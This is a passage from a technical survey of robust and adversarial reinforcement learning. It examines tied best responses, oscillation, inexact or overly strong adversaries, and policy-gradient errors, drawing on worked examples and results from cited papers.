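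They also bound the regret of their learning algorithm, which is its total shortfall over K episodes. One part of the bound grows like √K, so its average per episode shrinks to zero. Another part grows in proportion to K and reflects errors in computing the risk terms and the equilibrium at each step, which more episodes do not remove. The first part is proportional to

H(1 + (ln A)/ϵ),

where H is the length of an episode, A is the number of action combinations and ϵ measures how rational the players are. For H = 10 and A = 16, this factor falls from 38 at ϵ = 1 to 13 at ϵ = 10. More rational players thus have a tighter regret bound, but their policies react more sharply to errors.

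In tests on cooperative multi-agent tasks, the algorithm performed competitively when its agents played with partners from the same training run. With unfamiliar partners, it was substantially more robust than methods based on Nash equilibria. This supports bounded rationality as a model of other learners, who make mistakes but do not search for weaknesses. It gives less support for using that model against an attacker who can try many strategies and keep the one that works. A designer worried about such an attacker can still train on the smoothed cost, then test the finished policy against an adversary without the penalty to measure how much smoothing reduced its protection.

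## Does training reach the policies where best responses tie?

The three views differ on what an algorithm should do at a tie, which matters in practice only if training reaches one. Supporters of the first view point out that the kinks of Φ form a set of measure zero, so a policy chosen at random almost never lies on one. Their critics reply that training moves the policy toward a minimum rather than choosing it at random, and the minimum is often at a kink.

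### The measure-zero argument

A random starting policy has zero probability of lying on a kink, but the argument also needs this to hold after every update. *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman, 2020) proves that it does for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random sample. If the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, then for almost every constant step size, the gradient exists with probability one at every point the method visits.

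The few exceptional step sizes are those that map a region of positive measure to a set of measure zero. With the cost x²/2, a step size of 1 sends every x to 0, but any other step size only rescales the line. In matching pennies, an agent that starts at p = 0.6 with a step size of 0.025 moves to 0.55 and then lands on the kink at 0.5. If it starts at 0.6001, it misses the kink and ends up alternating between 0.5001 and 0.4501.

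The random start is necessary. Bianchi and colleagues give an example with two equally likely costs. One is 2x for negative x, the other is 2x for positive x, and each is 0 elsewhere. Their average is x, which has slope 1 everywhere. But software may return a slope of 0 for both costs at x = 0, so a run that starts there never moves.

Later papers extend the result to the methods commonly used to train neural policies. *Nonsmooth nonconvex stochastic heavy ball* (2023) covers momentum, and *Adam-family Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization with Convergence Guarantees* (2023) covers variants of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

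The argument can fail when the algorithm has to project the policy back onto the set of valid probabilities. In the earlier example of the safe and the risky action, the worst-case cost is 0.5 + 0.5p, where p is the probability of the risky action. With a step size of 0.1, an agent that starts at p = 0.3 reaches p = 0 after six steps, and every other start ends there too. At p = 0 all adversary strategies tie. If the adversary then chooses a cost of 0 for the risky action, the agent moves to p = 0.05 and returns to p = 0 at the next step. A softmax policy avoids this because it never gives an action a probability of exactly 0.

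For unconstrained training, the measure-zero argument shows that the choice among exactly tied responses almost never matters, but it does not show how close the policy gets to a tie.

### Why the optimum is often at a tie

Suppose the adversary plays several actions with positive probability at an equilibrium. Their average cost to the agent is Φ, and no action can have a cost above Φ, so each must have a cost of exactly Φ. These actions are therefore tied best responses to the agent's equilibrium policy.

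Such equilibria are common when both players move at the same time. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023) notes that a game with two actions per player has a unique mixed equilibrium exactly when it has no pure one, that is, none in which both players always play the same action. A cell of the cost matrix is a pure equilibrium if its cost is the highest in its column, so that the adversary cannot gain by switching, and the lowest in its row, so that the agent cannot either. If the costs are independent draws from one continuous distribution, an m × n game has such a cell with probability

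m! n! / (m + n − 1)!.

This is 2/3 for two actions each, 4% for five, and about 1 in 9,200 for ten.

Games in which the players take turns and see each other's moves are different. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) studies such games after adding random noise to the rewards. Both players have optimal strategies that never randomise, and the noise leaves a gap between the best move and the next best. Robust MDPs with (s, a)-rectangular sets resemble these games because nature sees the agent's action before it responds, so with tabular policies, ties at the optimum occur only by coincidence.

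When states share policy parameters, the optimum can again lie at a tie. In the first view's example, nature redirects some moves to whichever of states A and B has the higher expected cost, and Φ = 0.405(a + b) + 0.09 max(a, b), where a and b are those costs. Suppose one parameter x controls behaviour in both states, with a = (1 − x)² and b = (1 + x)² + δ. The costs tie only at x = −δ/4. The slope of Φ is −0.18 − 0.45δ just to the left of the tie and 0.18 − 0.45δ just to the right, so Φ has its minimum exactly at the tie for every δ between −0.4 and 0.4.

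### A unique equilibrium still has tied best responses

A game with a unique equilibrium can still have tied best responses. Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, and every adversary strategy is a best response to the agent's equilibrium strategy. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) repeats the well-known result that a matrix game with entries from a continuous distribution almost surely has a unique equilibrium, and *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) proves a similar result for correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal. Neither result implies that the best response is unique.

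Small changes to the payoffs do not remove the tie either. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses the fact that when the equilibrium is unique, actions outside it are strictly worse, and small payoff changes move the equilibrium continuously without changing which actions the players use. In the earlier example where the loss from matching on heads increases, the agent's optimal policy shifts, but the adversary's heads and tails still give the agent the same expected loss there, so the kink moves with the optimum.

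Random payoffs can even create a tie at the optimum. If the adversary in matching pennies has a third action that always costs the agent 0.5, the worst-case cost is the larger of |2p − 1| and 0.5, which is flat for p between 0.25 and 0.75. Inside this interval the third action is the only best response, so Φ is smooth and its gradient is zero. If the third action instead costs 0.50 when the agent plays heads and 0.51 when it plays tails, the flat section slopes down as p increases, and the only optimum is at p ≈ 0.751, where the third action ties with the adversary's heads action.

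### Oscillation next to a tie

In matching pennies, the agent with a step size of 0.1 jumped back and forth across the kink. With a step size of 0.025 and a start at p = 0.525, it makes smaller jumps, alternating forever between 0.525 and 0.475 at a worst-case cost of 0.05. Neither policy is at the tie, so the gradient exists at every step. This is consistent with the theorem of Bianchi and colleagues, which shows only that with a small constant step the policy eventually stays, with high probability, near the points where 0 is a generalised gradient.

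Other starting points give other pairs, such as 0.51 and 0.46, but the average worst-case cost of a pair is always 0.05, twice the step size.

If the step size is 0.025/√t at step t, the policy after t steps is within 0.05/√t of the kink. The worst-case cost is then at most 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.001 after 10,000. The usual theory for noisy, non-convex problems needs steps that shrink somewhat faster. *A differentiability framework for zigzag persistent homology via linear interpolation* (2026) states the standard conditions, which are Wang and Zou's two conditions on the step sizes and bounded iterates. A step size of 0.025/t qualifies, but an agent that starts at p = 1 then takes more than 12,000 steps to reach the kink. It takes 33 steps with 0.025/√t and 10 with a constant 0.025.

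Even these conditions guarantee only that the limit points are critical, meaning that 0 is a generalised gradient there. According to *Nonminimizing Attration of Stochastic Subgradient Methods on Semialgebraic Functions* (2026), stochastic subgradient steps can approach a critical point that is not a local minimum, even when continuous descent from the same starting point avoids it.

Averaging the policies is the other remedy. The average of 0.525 and 0.475 is the optimum. The average of 0.51 and 0.46 is 0.485, which has a worst-case cost of 0.03, below the pair's average of 0.05. With neural networks, the agent can save both policies and pick one at random before each episode. Averaging the networks' parameters is not the same as averaging the policies. Picking 0.525 or 0.475 with equal probability has an expected cost of 0 against both heads and tails, as long as the adversary does not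 know which policy the agent picked.

### Alternating best responses

The oscillation is much larger if the agent moves to its best response before the adversary adapts. In matching pennies, the agent then switches between always playing heads and always playing tails, each of which has a worst-case loss of 1.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove that adversarial training can cycle in the same way. Their agent is a linear classifier that predicts a label y, either 1 or −1, from a weighted sum of features. The adversary can shift each feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if its average, after multiplying by the correct label, is no larger than ε. For example, a feature with an average of 0.01 is non-robust when ε = 0.02.

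1. If the weight on the feature is positive, the adversary shifts the feature by 0.02 against the label, and its average becomes −0.01.
2. The classifier trains on the shifted data and learns a negative weight.
3. The adversary now shifts the feature the other way, and its average becomes 0.03.
4. The classifier learns a positive weight again.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features, the adversary is strong enough relative to the features' averages, and the penalty on large weights is large enough. Yet the game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives all non-robust features zero weight. Shifting a feature with zero weight doesn't change the loss, so all shifts tie. In the equilibrium the paper constructs, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by 0.01, half its limit, so the classifier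 can learn nothing from it.

In an experiment with about 2,000 such features and one robust feature that is correct 70% of the time, alternating training classified all the unaltered examples correctly and none robustly. Balcan and colleagues also trained directly on the worst-case loss, which has an explicit formula for a linear classifier, and got 70% standard and robust accuracy. The formula includes a term ε|w| for each weight w, with a kink at w = 0. The trained weights came close to zero without reaching it, as both sides of the dispute would predict.

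The result is weaker evidence against ordinary adversarial training, in which the agent takes one small step per attack. In classifying handwritten 0s and 1s, alternating training with one gradient step per round produced a classifier about as robust as direct training did. A second step per round lowered its robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and a third by almost 20.

### Breaking ties at random

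The choice among tied responses can matter a great deal when an algorithm builds a list of opponents instead of taking small steps. The double oracle method keeps a list of strategies for each player, solves the game restricted to those lists, and adds each player's best response to the other's solution. Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, analyse this method in a game where each player picks a number from 1 to n and the smaller number wins. Every number below the opponent's is a best response. If both players start at n and the method always picks the largest tied number, it moves down one number at a time and needs about n iterations.

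Dziwoki and Horčík add a small random amount to each strategy's payoff before choosing the best. This picks one of the tied numbers uniformly, so the chosen number roughly halves each iteration. The expected number of iterations is at most 1 + 4 ln n, or about 29 for n = 1,000 and 56 for a million. In a second game, beating the opponent by exactly one gives a payoff of 2 and other wins give 1, so the best response to any single number above 1 is unique. Random perturbations still reduce the number of iterations to order log n, because they sometimes outweigh a small difference in payoff.

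For fictitious play, they add noise from a Gumbel distribution. Each response then follows the same exponential formula as a best response with an entropy penalty. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a run finds a pair of strategies within ε of equilibrium with probability at least one half after

((2 + √(2 ln n)) / ε)²

iterations. For ε = 0.1 this is about 3,300 for a thousand strategies and 5,300 for a million.

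These gains depend on the structure of the game. On random matrix games, the perturbations did not speed up either method, and large ones could slow double oracle down. Perturbing every payoff also requires enumerating all the strategies, which is impossible for neural policies. In games with states, Dziwoki and Horčík instead perturb the rewards of individual transitions. Doing so reduced the number of iterations on a path-planning game in which the adversary multiplies the penalty for using one edge of a grid by ten.

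### Cycling in robust reinforcement learning

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) provide one of the more direct measurements in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. They train an agent to steer two wind turbines and an adversary to falsify the sensor readings, both in rounds of 250,000 time steps. They then test every saved agent against every saved adversary.

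When each agent trained only against the latest adversary, the adversaries consistently beat the agents they had trained against. The agent from round 6 could no longer cope with ordinary sensor noise, and the one from round 9 could no longer work with accurate sensors. Training against a random choice of all earlier adversaries did not converge either, and Quick and colleagues think that none of their schemes probably ever will. Still, the most robust agent came from round 7 of training against only the latest adversary. In its worst result, it produced 8% more power than the baseline, while two other controllers in the same comparison lost 32% and 39%.

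This is clear evidence of cycling but not of ties. Each round trains the agent for a long time against a fixed opponent, as in alternating best responses, and a network may forget a skill because it is no longer trained on it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) reduces forgetting by keeping a buffer of past worst cases, such as weather conditions for a self-driving car, and training on all of them. Without the buffer, training became unstable and the agent failed on more of the easy cases.

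A simpler statistic is the average percentage drop in performance from one evaluation to the next. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, report it for four simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. Here are their figures for training without an adversary and for standard adversarial training, in which agent and adversary learn in turn:

| Task | No adversary | Standard adversarial training |
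|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Walker | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Hopper | 33.4% | 30.2% |
| Cheetah | 4.5% | 6.9% |

The drops are about as large without an adversary, so most of them cannot come from switches between best responses. Adversarial training can also fail without ties. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) cites earlier work showing that this training can be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems, where the adversary's best response is unique if the penalty on its disturbances is large enough.

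### A measurement that would settle it

To find out whether a neural policy is near a harmful tie, one could freeze it and train many new adversaries against it. Let the two strongest that behave differently have costs that differ by Δ, and let g₁ and g₂ be the policy gradients against them. A step of size η against g₁ lowers the first cost by about η‖g₁‖² and changes the second by about −η g₁ · g₂. The runner-up therefore becomes the worst case if

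Δ < η (‖g₁‖² − g₁ · g₂),

and the switch does harm if g₁ · g₂ is negative. In matching pennies at p = 0.525, Δ is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 0.2, so the worst case switches at every step. If Δ stayed far above this threshold late in training, the measure-zero side would be right in practice as well as in theory.

The search for adversaries has to be thorough, because if it misses an adversary that does equally well, the best response will look unique. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 adversaries with different training settings and found little overlap between the strongest 5% for each defence. Adversaries tuned against one policy therefore cannot replace a new search against another. A search of that size on ten saved policies would require training 4,320 adversaries.

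Repeating the run with different settings would help to separate ties from other causes of the fluctuations. If the fluctuations come from noisy gradients, they should fade when the agent collects more episodes per update. If they come from steps that are too long for a smooth but sharply curved objective, they should disappear once the step size falls below a threshold. If they come from a kink at a tie, they should persist with more data and shrink only in proportion to the step size, with the worst case alternating among the same few adversaries.

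## What an inexact adversary does to the gradient

When an adversary's best strategies are nearly tied, it can play the wrong one and lose almost nothing, but Danskin's theorem gives the slope of Φ only from exact best responses. The double-loop methods of the first view get close to an exact best response by tightening the tolerance of each search, which is rarely practical in deep reinforcement learning. There, the adversary is usually a second network that learns alongside the agent, an attack optimized for a few gradient steps, or an estimate from sampled episodes. Researchers disagree about whether a nearly worst-case opponent gives a nearly correct gradient.

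### A reversed gradient for a loss of 0.04

In matching pennies at p = 0.51, the agent's cost is 0.02 if the adversary plays heads and −0.02 if it plays tails. Heads is the only best response, but playing tails lowers the adversary's payoff by only 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. That mistake changes the gradient from 2 to −2, so the agent increases p and moves away from the optimum at 1/2. At p = 0.501 the same mistake lowers the adversary's payoff by only 0.004, so the gradient can reverse under any error tolerance above zero.

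The adversary's shortfall is Φ(θ) − J(θ, ν). In this game, an adversary with a small shortfall can push the agent away from 1/2 only when p is already close to 1/2. If p is above 1/2 and the gradient 2(2q − 1) is negative, then q is below 1/2 and the expected cost (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is negative, so the shortfall exceeds Φ(p). If the shortfall never exceeds 0.04, the adversary can therefore push p away from 1/2 only while Φ is below 0.04, which requires p to be between 0.48 and 0.52.

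Something similar is true whenever J is convex in θ. Let θ* minimise Φ, let δ be the shortfall, and let g be the gradient against the adversary's actual strategy. Then

g · (θ − θ*) ≥ J(θ, ν) − J(θ*, ν) ≥ Φ(θ) − δ − Φ(θ*),

so a small enough step against g brings the policy closer to θ* as long as its worst-case cost is more than δ above the optimum. For tabular policies in rectangular robust MDPs, J is not convex, but gradient dominance gives a similar result. Its proof starts by comparing two policies under a worst-case kernel, and a kernel with shortfall δ adds exactly δ to the bound. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, five equally likely starting states and F = 0.01, a shortfall of 0.04 raises the guaranteed gap from 0.5 to 0.54.

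Neural policies have neither property, and the shortfall of a learned adversary may be large.

### An adversary stuck on a flat spot

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example where a bad adversary stops training. A network with a single weight θ sees one data point, with input 0 and correct output 0. The attacker may replace the input with any x′ between −1 and 1, and the loss is max(θx′, 0)². The worst-case loss is θ², which is smooth, and its gradient at θ = 1 is 2. But the loss is flat at x′ = 0, so a gradient-ascent attack that starts there never moves. The gradient with respect to θ is also 0 there, so training that starts at θ = 1 stays at a worst-case loss of 1, although the optimum is 0.

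The loss is also flat for negative x′, so a search from a uniformly random starting point fails half the time. The probability that ten independent searches all fail is about 1 in 1,000.

To detect poor attacks, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a first-order criterion. It is the largest increase in loss that the attacker could still achieve within its limits if the loss were linear around the current attack x:

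c(x) = max (x′ − x) · ∇ₓ loss, over all permitted x′.

This is the same idea as the quantity F in the first view, applied to the adversary instead of the agent. If the loss is concave in the attack, the criterion is an upper bound on the shortfall. In the example it isn't, and for θ = 1 the values are:

| Attack x′ | Loss | Shortfall | Criterion | Gradient in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
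| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The criterion is zero for both the best attack and useless attacks. In matching pennies at p = 0.51, it equals the shortfall, which is 0.04 for tails, but it does not indicate that the gradient has the wrong sign.

The criterion was more useful on real images. Wang, Ma and colleagues attacked an eight-layer network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and found that the closer an attack's criterion was to zero, the lower the network's accuracy and the higher its loss. They also found that accurate attacks matter mostly late in training. Using a crude one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust, which suggests that accurate early attacks are not essential for a good gradient.

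### Hold the kernel fixed, but use its costs

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020), by Russel and colleagues, combines robust MDPs with constraints on the policy and proposes a policy gradient algorithm for the combination. Wang and Zou corrected its derivation, which used the ordinary Q instead of the worst-case Q. They trace the mistake to ignoring that the worst-case kernel depends on the policy.

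This criticism is consistent with Danskin's theorem, which lets an algorithm hold the worst-case kernel fixed while it differentiates. As in the envelope theorems, changes in an exact best response have no first-order effect on the cost, so the algorithm can ignore how the kernel changes with the policy. But the remaining term is the policy gradient under the worst-case kernel, so both the visiting fractions d(s) and the expected future costs Q(s, a) have to come from that kernel. The algorithm has to find the worst case again after each policy update.

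For example, suppose that an agent can take a road that normally costs nothing or a detour that always costs 0.5. Nature may turn up to 10% of the trips by road into accidents that cost 10. The worst-case Q is 1 for the road and 0.5 for the detour, so if the agent takes the road with probability p, then

Φ(p) = 0.5 + 0.5p.

For any p above 0 there is no tie, and Φ is a straight line with slope 0.5, so the agent should learn to take the detour. The ordinary Q is 0 for the road. Using it gives a slope of −0.5, and the agent learns to always take the road, at twice the optimal worst-case cost. This gradient is wrong because it belongs to an adversary that never acts, whose shortfall here is p.

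An inexact adversary also weakens the argument for ignoring its movement. Let J = θν − ν²/2, so that the best response is ν = θ and Φ = θ²/2. At θ = 1, an adversary that plays 0.9 reaches a cost of 0.495, which is 99% of the worst case, but the gradient is 0.9 instead of 1. The error is ten times as large in relative terms. More generally, suppose that J curves downwards in ν with constant μ, and that moving ν changes the agent's gradient by at most m times the distance. The gradient error is then at most

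m √(2δ/μ),

so halving the error requires reducing the shortfall to a quarter.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) contains a convergence theorem with an error term of the same form, for adversaries that falsify the agent's observations. As training continues, the bound on the average squared gradient of the worst-case cost falls towards a floor proportional to m²δ/μ, where δ measures how inexact the adversary is. The theorem assumes that the problem curves strongly enough around the best response to make it unique. In matching pennies the cost is linear in q, so μ = 0 and the theorem does not apply to the reversal at p = 0.51.

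### The wrong future costs in deep reinforcement learning

The mistake in the 2020 derivation has a counterpart in neural methods, which estimate Q with a network called a critic. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, tested what happens when this critic ignores the adversary. In their setup, the adversary can change each component of a robot's action by up to a fixed amount. There is no adversary network. Instead, a worst-case critic learns from the equation

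Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[max over permitted changes Δ of Q(s′, a′ + Δ)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. With exact computation, each policy update leaves the worst-case cost the same or lowers it. In practice, projected gradient descent finds the maximum only approximately. The agent trains on a weighted combination of ordinary and worst-case costs, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary part.

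The experiments score each policy by its return, the total reward in an episode, so higher numbers are better. Nie and colleagues trained at least ten random seeds per method for two million steps in most tasks. They compared standard proximal policy optimisation (PPO), their method, and a copy of their method with an ordinary critic in place of the worst-case one. Under the strongest attack they tried, the returns were:

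| Task | PPO | Ordinary critic | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −114 | −40 | 523 |
| Walker2d | 1,319 | 1,415 | 1,936 |
| Hopper | 1,473 | 1,852 | 2,575 |

The worst-case critic does better than the ordinary critic on all three robots, by more than three combined standard errors on Hopper, about two on Ant and only about one on Walker2d. A poor gradient is a plausible explanation, but the critic in this method both selects the attack and estimates the costs that follow, so the comparison cannot show which of these two sources of error matters more.

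A worst-case critic is not enough by itself, however. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests WocaR-RL, an earlier method that learns such a critic for attacks on observations, without its usual penalty, which keeps the agent's action probabilities similar on true and falsified observations. On all three robots, it had the lowest worst-case return of six robust methods, with −89 on HalfCheetah.

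Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) explain why this penalty matters in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They bound the loss that an attack can cause by a term from either the ordinary or the worst-case critic, plus a multiple of the change in the action probabilities. If the attack hardly changes what the agent does, the two critics give nearly the same values. The bounds are loose, though. In the simplest one, which uses only the change in probabilities, the multiplier is 20,000 for γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 in size. Since no attack can then cause a loss greater than 200, the bound is informative only if the average change is below 1%.

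### Learned adversaries that miss the worst case

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaced the exact worst case with a second learner. Neither learner has to reach a best response before the other updates.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, gave the adversary a fixed share α of the control. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the other, the agent carries out a weighted average of the two actions. They chose ten agent gradient steps per adversary step in the first version and one in the second. In the first version, the agent therefore stayed closer to a best response than the adversary did, the reverse of what the first view recommends. They warn that small changes in the adversary may then cause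 dramatic changes in the agent's policy.

Tessler and colleagues tuned both versions on the Hopper robot, with five seeds per setting and 100 test episodes, and tested the policies on robots with different masses. On most tasks both versions did better than ordinary training, even without disturbances. Replacing the action worked best for α between 0.1 and 0.15. Averaging the actions gave no clear pattern, and slight changes in the settings could change the results radically. Inexact gradients could contribute to this, but so could the networks, which always choose a single action. Tessler and colleagues prove that the averaging version may require a policy that randomises, and such networks cannot reach a mixed optimum even with an exact adversary.

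An agent that trained against too weak an adversary should do well in normal conditions and fail against a new opponent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports this pattern for SA-ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training an adversary that falsifies its observations. The researchers tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. They compared it with their own method, Advis, which has no learned adversary:

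| Task | SA-ATLA, no attack | SA-ATLA, worst attack | Advis, no attack | Advis, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,401 | 343 | 4,781 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,261 | 869 | 2,600 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,132 | 222 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

An inexact adversary could explain SA-ATLA's results more easily than most others in this section. But the results do not show that the gradient pointed the wrong way at any particular moment, because an adversary that explores too few kinds of attack would leave the same weaknesses.

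Advis estimates the worst case from ordinary training episodes. It computes limits on how far any permitted false observation could shift the policy's output. Within these limits, it gives good actions the lowest possible probability and bad actions the highest. It then uses importance sampling, reweighting each episode by the product of the ratios between these worst-case probabilities and the original ones. These products can become extreme. After 100 steps, the weight is about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9 and about 13,800 if every ratio is 1.1. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode and gradually increases the permitted attack. In its tests, estimators with some bias but less variance generally worked better than an unbiased one.

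The Advis adversary is also inexact, but it errs by being too strong. It chooses the worst shift separately for each sampled action, and a single false observation may not be able to produce all of these shifts. The agent therefore trains against an opponent somewhat stronger than any real one, which lowers its returns when there is no attack.

Sometimes an adversary is inexact because of a bug. The same researchers found that the code for one early method incorrectly implemented a common attack search, a form of noisy gradient ascent, and that later codebases had inherited the error. Comparisons that rely on this code may partly reflect the faulty search.

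### Adversaries that are too strong

An exact adversary can also give a useless gradient. In the first section's example where nature sees the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities, the worst-case cost is 45 whatever the agent does, so the gradient is zero everywhere. A better search for the worst case would not change that.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a narrow bridge to illustrate the same problem. If the agent can go around the bridge, attacks near it teach the agent to take the other route. If the agent has to cross, an attack that always makes it fall removes the feedback it needs to learn. They therefore require each attack to leave a fraction α of the possible gain within reach. If the lowest achievable cost is 10 without attacks and 50 under the worst one, then α = 0.3 permits an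 attack only if an agent that adapts to it could bring the cost down to 38. In a small grid world, a planner that computed the worst case directly, without any policy gradient, became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. The version with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

Li, Lv and colleagues measured the price of strong adversaries on four simulated robots. They trained 17 agents per method and report the median one. The worst attack is the most damaging of six:

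| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training made the agents much more robust but reduced their returns without attacks by 32% to 72%. This is the opposite of the pattern for SA-ATLA, because the agents do almost as badly without an attack as with one, especially in Ant. Li, Lv and colleagues argue that the strongest adversary creates local optima where training gets stuck. In a game with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor policy.

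They then replaced the adversary with a weaker one, which chooses the false observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most and ignores the long-run cost. The return without attacks rose by 75% to 156%, and the return under the worst attack rose by 4% for Hopper, 61% for Ant, 173% for Walker2d and 209% for HalfCheetah. If the main problem had been an adversary too far from the worst case, this change should have lowered the returns. Their algorithm holds the new adversary fixed while differentiating, although Danskin's theorem does not justify this for an adversary that maximises something other than the agent's cost. The update is therefore only an approximate gradient of their new objective, but it still trained better policies.

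The results of Nie and colleagues for jointly trained adversaries are harder to interpret. On Ant without attacks, their baseline, which uses both versions from Tessler and colleagues, reached a return of 705, compared with 5,548 for ordinary training. Under the strongest attack, it reached 56, compared with 719. Such low returns in every condition suggest that the adversary was too strong. But Tessler and colleagues had found improvements on most tasks, so unsuitable settings may also explain the low returns. In their own experiments, the version that replaces actions did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, and they offer the same two explanations. Giving the adversary more steps than the agent also lowered performance, although the agent then received fewer updates within the same budget.

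Wu and colleagues tested the strength of the adversary more directly, on a simulated walking robot with five seeds. Weakening the adversary when the robot was close to falling gave higher and steadier returns than leaving the adversary unchanged, and strengthening it at those moments destabilised training. They also found a source of error in the agent's own cost estimates. Their learner keeps two critics and uses the higher cost estimate, so if the critics estimate 10 and 14, it uses 14 instead of the average, 12. The critics disagree more under attack, which increases this upward bias. A constant bias of 0.1 at every step adds up to almost 10 for γ = 0.99. This error distorts the policy gradient even if the adversary plays an exact best response.
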